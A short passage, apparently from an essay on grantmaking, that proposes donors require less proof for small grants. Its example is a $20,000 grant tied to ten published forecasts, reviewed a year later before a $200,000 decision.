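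Donors can reduce these costs by asking for less proof when the gift is smaller. A new group with a plausible plan might receive $20,000 if it publishes ten forecasts about what it will do with the money. A year later, it has a short record that the donor can review before deciding whether to give $200,000.
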